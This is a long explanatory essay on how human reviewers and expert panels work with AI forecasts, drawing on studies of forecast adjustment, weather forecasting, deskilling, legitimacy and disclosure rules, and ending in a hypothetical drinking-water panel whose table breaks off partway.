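The high-risk category includes AI used for listed purposes in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and border control, as well as AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as lifts. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

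Many forecasting exercises fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. A system that predicts whether a particular person will repay a loan is high-risk, but one that estimates next year's measles cases usually isn't. The use matters as much as the method, so a flood model might be high-risk as a safety component in running a water supply but not when it informs a report. The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research. Most organisers of expert elicitation will therefore have to decide for themselves what a reviewer should do, and find out whether it works.

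### When companies adjust their forecasts

For decades, many companies have used software to forecast sales and let staff override the results. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved the changes.

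Staff adjusted an average of 75% of the forecasts. The food company adjusted 91%. The retailer, with four forecasters and over 26,000 forecasts a week, adjusted about 8%. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time.

Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, where the error is the gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales. That modest gain conceals large differences between kinds of adjustment:

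| Kind of adjustment | Effect on accuracy | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Tended to improve it | Staff risked a large change only when they had reliable information |
| Small | Made little difference or reduced it | Staff were tinkering, or hedging on weak information |
| Downward | Usually more helpful | Staff were realistic about bad news |
| Upward | Much less helpful | Staff were too optimistic, for example about promotions |

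More than a third of the upward adjustments at these three companies went in the wrong direction. For example, if the software predicted sales of 600, a forecaster might raise the figure to 650, and the company might then sell only 580. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have increased the improvement from 3.6 points to over 20. They don't recommend the ban, since sales sometimes rise for reasons the software has no data on.

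*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the full journal analysis, reports the same general pattern but is more negative about small changes, which often reduced accuracy. The data show which adjustments improved forecasts, but the companies did not assign adjustments at random. Large changes probably worked because staff had good information when they made them. Forcing staff to make larger changes would therefore not make their forecasts more accurate.

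Staff also found explanations for sales movements that were really random. In a meeting, a manager might attribute a rise to customers stocking up before a price increase, and a colleague would explain why the same thing hadn't happened the year before. Fildes and Goodwin think such explanations made forecasters overconfident. A consultant told the two researchers that people in meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts they discuss early on, and accept later ones unchanged once they are tired.

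The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters often gave as their forecast the amount of stock that would be enough in all but extreme cases, while the software estimated likely sales. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to estimate the most likely demand first and then allow for the costs of having too much or too little stock.

A more accurate forecast can also lead to a worse business result if nobody takes that second step. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a study by Fahse and colleagues in which a bakery used AI support to forecast the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw away less food, but it sold less overall.

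### An experiment with three levels of human involvement

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, randomly assigned products to different levels of human review, which avoided much of the problem of people choosing which forecasts to adjust. The study covered 1,888 products that a large consumer-goods company supplied to an online retailer in China. A machine-learning system forecast demand in six steps. People could intervene in no steps for 873 products, two main steps for 746, and all six for 269.

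The reviewers were 15 company forecasters, each with more than four years' experience. They could consult colleagues about promotions, marketing changes or production problems. The table shows the average errors, as a share of actual demand, for forecasts two weeks ahead. New products had been on sale for less than six months.

| People could intervene in | Error on new products | Error on established products |
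|---|---|---|
| No steps | 81% | 50% |
| Two steps | 100% | 31% |
| All six steps | 199% | 55% |

For established products, letting people intervene in two of the six steps cut the error by more than a third, but letting them intervene in all six made no significant difference. For new products, letting people intervene in every step more than doubled the error.

The results changed over a 13-week horizon. For established products, the reported error fell from 159% with no intervention to 78% with intervention in all six steps. For new products, it rose from 105% to 223%. The paper doesn't define this measure clearly. It could be forecast demand divided by actual demand, in which case 100% would be perfect. Under either interpretation, full intervention gave the best result for established products and the worst for new ones.

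Revilla and colleagues conclude that people help most with stable products and long horizons, and least with new products and short horizons. This counts against the common view that human judgement is most useful where data are scarce. They suggest that people see false patterns in a few noisy sales figures, while a model can learn from related products. *Human Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (2020), an MIT thesis that Saenz supervised, also reports poor results when people could override every step, and attributes them to heavy overriding.

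These results may not generalize, because the analysis uses only the last week of the 50-week experiment, in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted shopping in China. The 199% figure also comes from only about 70 products, if new products were spread evenly between the groups.

The experiment's results are also a poor guide to many elicitations, because a retailer's model can compare a new shampoo with hundreds of older ones, but no model has that many comparable cases for the first accident at a new type of reactor. The results are more relevant to an agency that uses an AI system to make many similar forecasts, such as weekly hospital admissions, and is deciding how often staff should change them.

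### How to score an override

An agency can measure whether overrides help by saving the model's forecast before anyone changes it and scoring both versions when the question resolves. If m is the model's probability, f is the final one and o is the outcome (1 or 0), the value of the override is the model's Brier score minus the final score:

Value of override = (m − o)² − (f − o)²

A positive value means the override helped. If a reviewer lowers a forecast from 0.7 to 0.5 and the event happens, the model's forecast scores 0.09 and the final forecast scores 0.25, so the value is −0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.25, and the value is 0.24.

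One such result says little about the reviewer, because a sensible override can look bad after an unlikely outcome. If the true probability is q, the expected value of the override is:

(m − q)² − (f − q)²

Lowering 0.7 to 0.5 therefore helps on average if the true probability is below 0.6, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the true probability is 0.5, as the reviewer estimated, the expected gain is 0.04. Each override either loses 0.16 or gains 0.24, so the agency would need about 200 such overrides to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small average gain.

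Small overrides are almost impossible to evaluate. A reviewer who moves a forecast exactly to the true probability improves its Brier score by the square of the change on average, so correcting 0.70 to 0.68 gains only 0.0004. Detecting that improvement would take about 17,000 such overrides. Company staff who made small changes to forecasts therefore spent time on work that could hardly have helped, even if the changes were right.

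The score doesn't count errors that the reviewer misses, so a reviewer who never changes anything gets zero on every forecast. To measure missed errors, the agency needs a sample of forecasts for which the reviewer has made a separate estimate, or in which someone has planted an error. It should also score all the overrides, since reviewers tend to remember the ones that worked.

### Fifty years of weather forecasting

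Weather forecasters have worked with computer guidance since the late 1950s, and they learn within days how their forecasts turned out. In January 1977, Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist at the US National Weather Service, warned of "meteorological cancer". *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) describes forecasters who came to work, accepted the computer's output, put it into words and went home without using their knowledge of meteorology.

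Snellman thought that the incentives encouraged forecasters to protect themselves by passing on the model's output, even if they suspected it was wrong. Forecasters who departed from the guidance usually got criticism if they were wrong but seldom got praise if they were right. An agency gives its reviewers the same incentive if it investigates every failed override but ignores cases where a reviewer should have overridden the model and didn't.

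In December 1975 his region responded by starting what was in effect a large override-scoring programme. Every week it used Brier scores to compare each office's rain probabilities with the model's, and ranked the offices by how much they had improved on the model. Ranking them this way allowed for rain being harder to predict in some places than in others.

That winter, the region's forecasters issued their best rain forecasts yet and improved on the guidance for the later forecast periods by more than they ever had. Snellman puts the typical human improvement at about 10%. He credits motivation and competition for the better results, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from one winter with no comparison group. San Francisco, the top office, also had continuous satellite films, so some of its success probably came from better information.

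The programme also showed how an average score can hide the errors that matter most. At 16 airports between March and September 1976, the model correctly predicted 11% of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, and the forecasters predicted 28%. For poor visibility, the figures were 13% and about a third. The two sets of forecasts were about equally good on the Weather Service's official score. Snellman disagreed, since pilots most need to know about low cloud and fog. However, hit rates don't count false alarms, so a forecaster can raise theirs by predicting fog more often.

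The reliance on guidance that worried Snellman continued to grow. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* reports that this reliance has been particularly evident in the Weather Service since the late 1990s, when forecasters began using model output as the starting point for a gridded database of forecasts.

Later measurements show that human forecasters add less when the computer guidance is better. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, scored two decades of American forecasts. For next-day heavy rain, forecasters improved on two American models by 20% to 40%, but on the better European model by only 5% to 15%. They did not beat the best guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected them for known biases.

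Forecasters generally improved on the temperature guidance by a large margin when they changed it by at least 8°F (4.4°C). This matches the finding from the companies, in a field with much better feedback. It also means that a comparison with a basic model can exaggerate what people add. Before an agency credits reviewers with improving an AI forecast, it should check whether a simple statistical correction of the same forecast would have done as well.

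Some of the guidance now comes from AI models, which learn patterns from decades of past weather, while earlier models calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics model on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European weather centre began running its own AI model operationally alongside its physics model in February 2025, and the US weather agency NOAA followed in December.

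NOAA said that its main AI model predicts the paths of tropical storms better than its physics-based counterpart at longer range, but predicts their intensity less well. A forecaster who knows this can rely on the AI model for a storm's path and use other sources for its intensity. Knowing a specific weakness like this is a much better basis for an override than general distrust of AI. However, agencies have not used these models long enough to have a long record of what people add to them, and forecasters must relearn a model's weaknesses each time a new version replaces it.

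### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Snellman asked whether forecasters who normally accept the guidance could perform well in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who play important matches without ever practising. His evidence was only suggestive, such as a slight decline in the accuracy of Chicago's forecasts over six years, and he admitted that it could have other explanations.

Stronger evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence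 interval for the fall is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying. But the study was observational, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas. When doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate, although that difference could be due to chance.

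The colonoscopy result applies only partly to forecasting. A colonoscopy requires constant attention to a live video, and a doctor who expects the AI to highlight growths may simply look less carefully. Experts on an elicitation panel have days to think, and most estimate probabilities so rarely that they have little practised skill to lose. Staff who forecast every week and then switch to reviewing an AI system's output are more like the doctors.

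Noticing that a forecasting model has gone wrong is quite like recognising that a cockpit instrument has failed, so research on pilots may be relevant to people who review AI forecasts. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. Many had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

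If an AI system is always available and more accurate than its reviewers, its forecasts do not get worse when the reviewers lose skill, but their review becomes less useful. The agency may not notice this until the system fails. An agency that pays for reviewers as a safeguard therefore has to maintain their skill, or the safeguard may stop working.

### Measures that could help

Reviewing fewer forecasts is often the easiest improvement. Thomas Olavson, who leads a team that forecasts how much computing capacity Google will need, argues in *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* that people should spend more time on a forecast when improving it would save more money. People have no time to review the forecasts that Google updates daily. Forecasts for data centres justify long discussion because the centres take years to build and a shortage costs far more than empty space.

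Google also tried removing people from a high-stakes forecast of how many machines it would need. Its internal customers and finance staff had often disagreed by a factor of two, so Olavson's team built a purely statistical forecast. The ranges were so wide that Google would have had to triple its safety stock, and it never used the system. Some of the information the forecast lacked was in the customers' plans for new products, which past data didn't contain.

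The team later began comparing the customers' forecast with one or more statistical forecasts. Someone must explain any large gap before the final forecast is approved, and the people who approve it must answer for the costs of both shortages and excess. This gives reviewers a reason to care about errors in either direction. Olavson reports that this practice works well but gives no controlled comparison.

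Banning small changes, which seems an obvious response to the company data, reduced accuracy when Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) tested it in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*. Participants received statistical forecasts for products that sometimes had promotions, and one group could not make small adjustments. That group made fewer unnecessary changes, but it also made fewer useful ones. Some of its changes were too large, perhaps because people who wanted to add, for example, 3% and couldn't added 10% instead.

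Another group received advice to adjust only the forecasts for promotion periods. The advice encouraged better use of the system, but people often ignored it, and accuracy did not improve. Surprisingly, they also found the advice less acceptable than the ban. An agency should therefore test any such rule on its own staff before adopting it.

Written reasons are another common proposal, but Green notes that nobody had shown they make oversight work. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every adjustment and reviewing large errors afterwards without blame. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

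People can invent a plausible reason for almost any change, so a box marked "reason" is unlikely to stop bad overrides. The form could instead ask what information the reviewer has that the model didn't, and where the agency can check it. That would allow "the factory closed on Tuesday" but not "the forecast looks high." After a year, the agency could compare the scores of overrides by kind of reason and stop accepting the kinds that didn't improve the forecasts.

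Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. They may also help reviewers stay alert, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage partly for this reason.

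An organiser could test reviewers by planting errors in forecasts, such as changing a date in the evidence, swapping "more than" for "less than", or replacing a probability with its opposite. They would need to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the forecasts. No trial appears to have tested this with AI forecasts. The method also tests only for errors that a reviewer could in principle see, so a reviewer who catches every swapped date may still fail to notice that a system is consistently overconfident about elections.

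Regular practice without the AI helps reviewers keep their forecasting skill and provides information that override scores miss. An agency could pick one forecast in ten at random and have the reviewer make an estimate before seeing the AI's. Scoring both would show whether the reviewer is still good enough to correct the AI, and on which subjects. If the reviewer's estimates are less accurate but wrong in different ways, the agency may gain more by averaging them with the AI's than by letting the reviewer override it.

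## What makes an AI-assisted forecast legitimate?

A forecast is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it as a basis for decisions, even if they dislike it or would have given a different number. Using AI can weaken that reason without making the forecast less accurate, usually because outsiders can't tell who made the estimate or because nobody will take responsibility for it.

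Suppose a city closes a school because an AI system gives the building a 30% chance of flooding within ten years. The system may be well calibrated, but if the city keeps its evidence secret and won't listen to parents who know where the water collects, the parents have only the city's word that 30% is right. Legitimacy is separate from trust, since parents might believe a worthless forecast because a likeable engineer presented it, or reject a sound one because it came from a computer.

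Accuracy still matters to legitimacy. If the city knows that an AI system predicts floods better than its expert panel, running the panel fairly doesn't give residents enough reason to accept the worse forecast. When nobody can score the forecasts, residents have to rely much more on how the city produced them: whom it listened to, whether its steps were fair and open, whether anyone could question the result, and who answers for it.

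### Who was heard

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, depends heavily on being seen to include views from around the world. Governments take its reports seriously because hundreds of international experts write them and all the member states approve them, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). For its next major assessment, the IPCC chose 664 experts from 3,771 candidates and checked them all for conflicts of interest. MeteoWeb's *Clima, l’IPCC conclude la selezione degli autori per il settimo rapporto* (2025) reports that 51% of those chosen come from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44% for the previous assessment.

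An expert with a place on the panel may still lack the time to contribute. India, Kenya and several other countries want a later deadline for the IPCC's reports, saying that scientists from poorer countries struggle to take time off for the unpaid work. Many richer countries and small island states want the reports by 2028, in time for UN climate talks. AI tools could help scientists without research assistants keep up, but governments could also use the tools' speed to justify a deadline that excludes those scientists.

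An organiser can add a Kenyan hydrologist to a simulated panel by writing another prompt, but they still haven't consulted a real one. No real hydrologist is there to object if the persona gets their view wrong, and the model may know little about Kenyan rivers. An organiser who can't recruit anyone from a region should report the gap instead of filling it with a persona.

A study can hear from people without giving everyone a vote on the facts. Residents below a dam can report that the warning siren doesn't work, and they have a claim to be heard on which harms the study should count, but they don't need to estimate the strength of the dam's concrete.

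### Does a human reviewer make people accept a forecast?

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to each judge one of three arrangements: EU politicians deciding alone, an AI system deciding alone, or both deciding together. People thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. But they rated the process and its results no differently whether politicians decided alone or with AI, and they tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The participants judged descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether the politicians working with AI would have improved any decisions.

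In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants predicted how students had ranked on a standardised test and could choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts by only 2 points chose the model about as often as those who could adjust them by 10.

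A little control therefore made people much more willing to use the model. It also made their forecasts more accurate, because the model forecast better than the people who would otherwise have ignored it. But this doesn't mean their adjustments improved the model's forecasts.

Neither experiment tested a reviewer who has no real influence, so neither directly shows that such a reviewer raises acceptance without improving the forecasts. It is quite likely, though, because people respond to descriptions that mention human involvement, and reviewers often fail to improve forecasts in practice. If so, an agency could gain acceptance cheaply by paying someone to approve everything. To guard against this, it should publish how many forecasts the reviewer saw, how many the reviewer changed and whether the changes helped. Residents could then see, for example, that a reviewer had approved all 4,000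 forecasts without changing any.

Giving affected people a hearing may be a better way to earn acceptance. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI's procedure included a hearing and its decision was easier to interpret. A hearing improves a forecast's legitimacy only if someone can change the forecast in response to it.

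### When "expert judgement" is partly a model's

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching specialists helped write the criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. The specialists found it tedious to rate whole conversations, so the developers took over, reasoning that they had learned how the specialists would apply the criteria. A language model also scored the answers. The specialists influenced the scores, but calling the scores their judgement would be misleading.

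The same can happen gradually in an elicitation. A model drafts 12 estimates, 12 busy experts approve them, and the report describes the result as expert judgement. Readers will assume that the experts worked out their own views, but they may only have decided not to object to the model's estimates.

A rule for systematic reviews helps to decide what AI use the organiser of an elicitation must disclose. In *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) tell systematic reviewers to declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". Reviewers generally needn't declare help with spelling or grammar. A tool that proposes a probability clearly suggests a judgement. So does one that picks out the main arguments for the panel, because doing so involves judging which arguments are important.

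Flemyng and colleagues also ask for the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it is good enough for the task, its limitations, and any interests the authors have in it. An elicitation report also needs to include when the experts saw the AI's work. A short statement could be enough: "Twelve experts made private estimates. They then read a summary by the named model, and nine changed their estimates. The experts did not see the model's own estimate of 22%, and it is not part of the result."

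### What experts agree to when they give their reasons

The chatbot team collected over 130 dialogues by asking 18 teaching specialists to write replies to a simulated lecturer. It then used AI to turn these into 1,000 synthetic dialogues for training. One specialist joked uneasily about giving the system "all my tips and tricks" while it tried to take their job. The specialists trusted their own university, but said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project.

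Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether a team will use experts' contributions for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest agreements that limit later uses, and credit or shared rights for experts whose knowledge becomes central to a system. They studied one team at one university, so their results don't show how common these worries are, but the recommendations would be very easy for an organiser to adopt.

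An expert who shares a rationale with fellow panellists hasn't agreed to let a software company keep it. Organisers should ask separately for permission to process the rationale with an AI tool, to publish it, and to use it to train a model or imitate the expert. The last permission needs the most care because a rationale's influence is harder to remove from a trained model than its text is from a report. An expert who refuses should still be able to take part. Otherwise the panel will lose the people most sceptical of AI, which may change its estimates.

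### When nobody can repeat the result

Companies update and withdraw their models, and a web search used for a forecast will return different pages if repeated a month later. Even with the same model, small changes can matter. The chatbot team's technical lead found that adding something to the prompt could change its AI judge's scores.

Nobody can repeat a human panel exactly, but people still accept panels if the record is good enough to examine. An AI-assisted forecast may not be exactly repeatable either, so it needs a similar record, including the prompts, settings, evidence and unedited answers. An organiser can go further by storing a copy of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and rerunning it later. That may mean using a less accurate model, so for most forecasts a complete record alone is the better choice.

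The record must include the runs the organiser didn't use. Suppose a model's answers vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An organiser who runs it 20 times can expect the highest answer to be about 29%, and could publish that one as the model's forecast. Nobody can afford to convene a human panel 20 times, so elicitation reports have never needed a safeguard against this kind of selection.

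### A developer's model judging the risks of AI

Suppose an AI company asks its own model how likely its next system is to help someone attack a power grid. The company has an interest in the answer, but outsiders can't always tell whether it would prefer a high number or a low one. A low number makes the release easier to defend, while a high one may impress investors or support rules that would burden smaller rivals. The company also trained the model, wrote the prompt, chose the evidence and decides what to publish.

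The problem remains even if everyone at the company is honest. The AI risk specialists who objected to simulated panels pointed out that a model's errors about what similar systems can do may affect the whole assessment. Declaring the interest, as Flemyng and colleagues require, warns readers about the problem but does not correct the estimate.

Using another company's model reduces the developer's control over the answer. This only partly solves the problem, because rival companies share an interest in how the public sees AI and their models often make similar errors. People with no stake in the developer should therefore choose the questions and keep the record, and an independent human panel should give its own estimates. The developer's model can still contribute evidence. Before relying on its estimate of the risk of a disaster, organisers could ask it to predict something they can soon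 check, such as the next system's score on a test of hacking skill.

### Can predictions serve power?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) that most predictions contain "veiled orders". When a technology executive announces that his product will transform the world, people who believe him buy it and help make the prediction come true. She advises readers to ask who is predicting, what evidence they have and who gains if others believe them. She also thinks people should refuse to let technology companies choose the questions.

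Her argument is strongest where the people using a prediction control what happens next. LiFO's *Τa chatbot δεν λένε την αλήθεια. Απλώς τη μαντεύουν* describes an example from her book *Prophecy*, in which an algorithm rates someone as unemployable. If many companies use similar tools, that person may never find work. The prediction will then look accurate because it caused the outcome, so a good Brier score would not justify using the system.

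The argument is much weaker for a forecast of rainfall, because an official can't make it rain by announcing it. Véliz does not deny that statistics are useful, according to El Español's *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026), but the reviewer thinks her riskiest step is treating science-based tools as essentially the same as oracles. Motives also don't settle whether a forecast is right, since an insurer may profit from a flood warning that proves correct.

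Explicit forecasts can also work against powerful people. As Harford recounts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions because respected analysts of the Cold War contradicted one another. The specialists' predictions were barely better than chance. At the Harvard Kennedy School conference, Tetlock said that high-status forecasters have little incentive to give numbers, since they can at best tie and they risk losing status if they are wrong. An executive who had to give a probability and a date would be less free to make grand claims.

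Anyone who chooses a policy because of what it will cause is making a prediction, and refusing to state that prediction only makes it harder for others to challenge. This applies to Véliz, who says she would rather help build a better future than predict one, relying on causal relationships that people partly understand.

Scoring forecasts doesn't address who sets the questions. A panel's forecasts of how quickly AI will replace office workers could score well even if nobody asked the workers what they wanted to know. An organiser can address this by letting affected people propose questions before the panel starts, and by publishing the reasons for rejecting any of them.

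### What existing rules require

The most detailed relevant rules come from reviews of published research. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish such reviews, backed the RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations. Under their joint statement, by Flemyng and colleagues, authors are accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must plan and justify that use in advance, and show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

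The rules don't treat human work as automatically safer. When one person screens abstracts for a review, the estimated risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is 13%, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest that using AI as a second screener could reduce this risk. They also warn that developers may have trained or tested a tool only on English-language or open-access papers. Whether that matters depends on the review's subject.

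RAISE is a good starting point for elicitation, though it was designed for a different task. Several people who wrote it also wrote the joint statement, so the statement's endorsement of RAISE isn't independent. The recommendations are still changing. According to a presentation on the National Academies website, the RAISE team posted the first version in September 2024 and a three-paper version in summer 2025, which it has since updated twice.

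The IPCC has moved more slowly. In March 2026, its member governments put off a review of its general principles and procedures. An IPCC (2026) background paper from May covers the UN's principles for ethical AI and the generative AI guidance for the UN's seventh Global Environment Outlook. In October, governments agreed on a new process to ensure the appropriate use of AI in the IPCC's work, as Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports. *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* explains that this needs agreement between governments as well as technical advice, because part of the IPCC's job is to give countries a shared picture of reality. A more efficient summary would not provide that shared picture if half of the countries refused to accept it.

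Some rules that predate current AI tools are still useful. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) has separate groups define the problem, plan the study and run the elicitation. This makes it harder for whoever wants the answer to influence it. An organiser who used one AI system for all three tasks would lose much of that protection, even if three different committees supervised the system.

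Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) requires US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements. A fluent AI-written rationale can easily blur this distinction. Organisers could check each AI rationale against the directive's standards before the experts read it.

### Publishing people and AI side by side

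Bright Line Watch, an academic group that monitors American democracy, offers an example of disclosure in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The group surveyed 568 political scientists in July and asked them to forecast six possible threats to democracy, such as a president suspending the right to challenge detention in court. It published their forecasts beside those of the Metaculus community and three AI systems, from the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

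The group reported these forecasts separately, so readers can see where the sources disagree. Political scientists' past forecasts had been too pessimistic, so the group used that record to adjust their new ones, but it also showed the unadjusted medians. The adjusted expert forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. Metaculus gave 17%, and the AI systems gave 26% to 42%.

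Bright Line Watch also compared Metaculus with the AI systems on a longer list of questions. The forecasts for 2027–2028 were similar, with a correlation of 0.88 between Metaculus and the median AI forecast. For 2025–2026, the correlation was only 0.30, largely because the forecasters disagreed about whether some of the events had already happened.

| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | What followed |
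|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior military leader joins an election campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Metaculus resolved it as "yes" |
| A firm gets a $100 million government benefit after $1 million goes to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Metaculus resolved it as "yes" |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | The question stayed open |
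| The Justice Department announces a case against a leading opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | The question stayed open |

On the first question, Preseen and FutureSearch had found a former vice admiral who had filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty. Human forecasters had missed her. Because the systems gave their reasons, Bright Line Watch could check the claim, and Metaculus resolved the question. AI rationales also led Metaculus to annul a question about mergers whose rules proved faulty.

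If the group had published only an average, readers would have seen a moderately high forecast and no sign that the event had already happened. The last two rows of the table are an equally good reason to publish rationales. In those rows, Preseen and FutureSearch gave high probabilities because of how they interpreted events that had already happened, while Mantic stayed close to Metaculus. Someone had to decide whether the evidence supported a "yes" and explain that decision. Bright Line Watch did not find the evidence strong enough to recommend one.

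An online companion, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), lets readers search the AI systems' reasons as the companies supplied them. It keeps resolved and annulled questions visible, so the systems' mistakes stay on the record. It also gives the date of each forecast. Mantic's are from 16 June and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so some of the differences between them may reflect eight weeks of news.

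The disclosure is less complete for the human forecasters. Most of the political scientists came from a list of faculty at American institutions, and the survey kept them anonymous. They gave no reasons for their forecasts because there was too little time to ask for them. In one part of the survey, forecasters had to assume that an event had happened and predict what would follow. FutureSearch's written reasons for one answer showed that it had not made that assumption. Some of the experts may have made the same mistake, but nobody can check without their reasons.

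## What would a sound procedure look like in practice?

A sound procedure records the experts' own estimates before they see the AI's, reports the two sets separately, and names the people responsible for the published figure. Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure of this kind with an expert panel, and the evidence for its individual steps varies.

| Step | Who does it | What supports it |
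|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the event and the decision it serves | The agency and the panel's chair | Argument: only the agency knows what it has to decide |
| 2. Draft the evidence file, check its sources and look for gaps | An AI tool drafts, a specialist checks | Tests of similar work on medical guidelines |
| 3. Estimate privately, with a range and reasons | Each expert | Argument, with indirect support from experiments on groups and advice |
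| 4. Show the AI's forecast and reasons | The facilitator | Experiments in which AI advice helped individuals, but none with expert panels |
| 5. Discuss, then revise privately | The experts | Experiments in which Delphi groups beat open meetings |
| 6. Find out why the estimates moved | The chair | Argument |
| 7. Report the human, AI and combined figures | The chair and the panel | Argument |
| 8. Keep a log and score the figures later | Agency staff | Argument, and long practice in weather forecasting |

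The order follows the IDEA protocol, which *Who to Trust?* (2018) sets out for ecologists. The experts see the AI's forecast when they first see one another's estimates, so each expert has already recorded an estimate.

### An invented panel

In this hypothetical example, an agency that regulates drinking water must decide whether to make utilities install manual backup controls. It asks eight experts how likely it is that a cyberattack will cut off drinking water to at least 10,000 people for at least 24 hours within the next two years.

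Before anyone makes a forecast, the agency works out what each mistake would cost. If it orders the controls and no such attack happens, it will have wasted $6 million. If it doesn't order them and an attack does happen, the country will be $14 million worse off than with them. The agency should order the controls if the probability of an attack is above 6/(6 + 14), or 30%. Setting this threshold first stops officials from picking one that suits the forecast.

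An AI tool drafts a 15-page evidence file. A specialist opens the sources behind its main claims and does her own search for anything missing. She finds that the file omits utilities' confidential incident reports to the agency, which the tool couldn't open, and adds a summary of them.

Each expert reads the file and privately gives a probability, a range and reasons. The probabilities average 20%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

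The facilitator then shows the experts an AI system's forecast of 45% and its reasons, which include a figure that was not in the file: ten similar countries had 26 such outages over ten years. At that rate, a country has a 26% chance of an outage each year and about a 45% chance over two years (1 − 0.74²). After a discussion, the experts privately revise their estimates. The average rises to 33% and the spread falls to 5 points.

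| Expert | First estimate | Revised estimate | Weight of advice | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 27% | 0.55 | Had not known about most of the outages abroad |
| B | 10% | 30% | 0.57 | Had assumed that such outages rarely last a day |
| C | 12% | 30% | 0.55 | The AI's forecast was much higher |
| D | 15% | 33% | 0.60 | The AI's forecast was much higher |
| E | 20% | 30% | 0.40 | Learned from F that many utilities use the same control software |
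| F | 25% | 35% | 0.50 | The other experts were moving up |
| G | 33% | 39% | 0.50 | The AI's forecast was higher |
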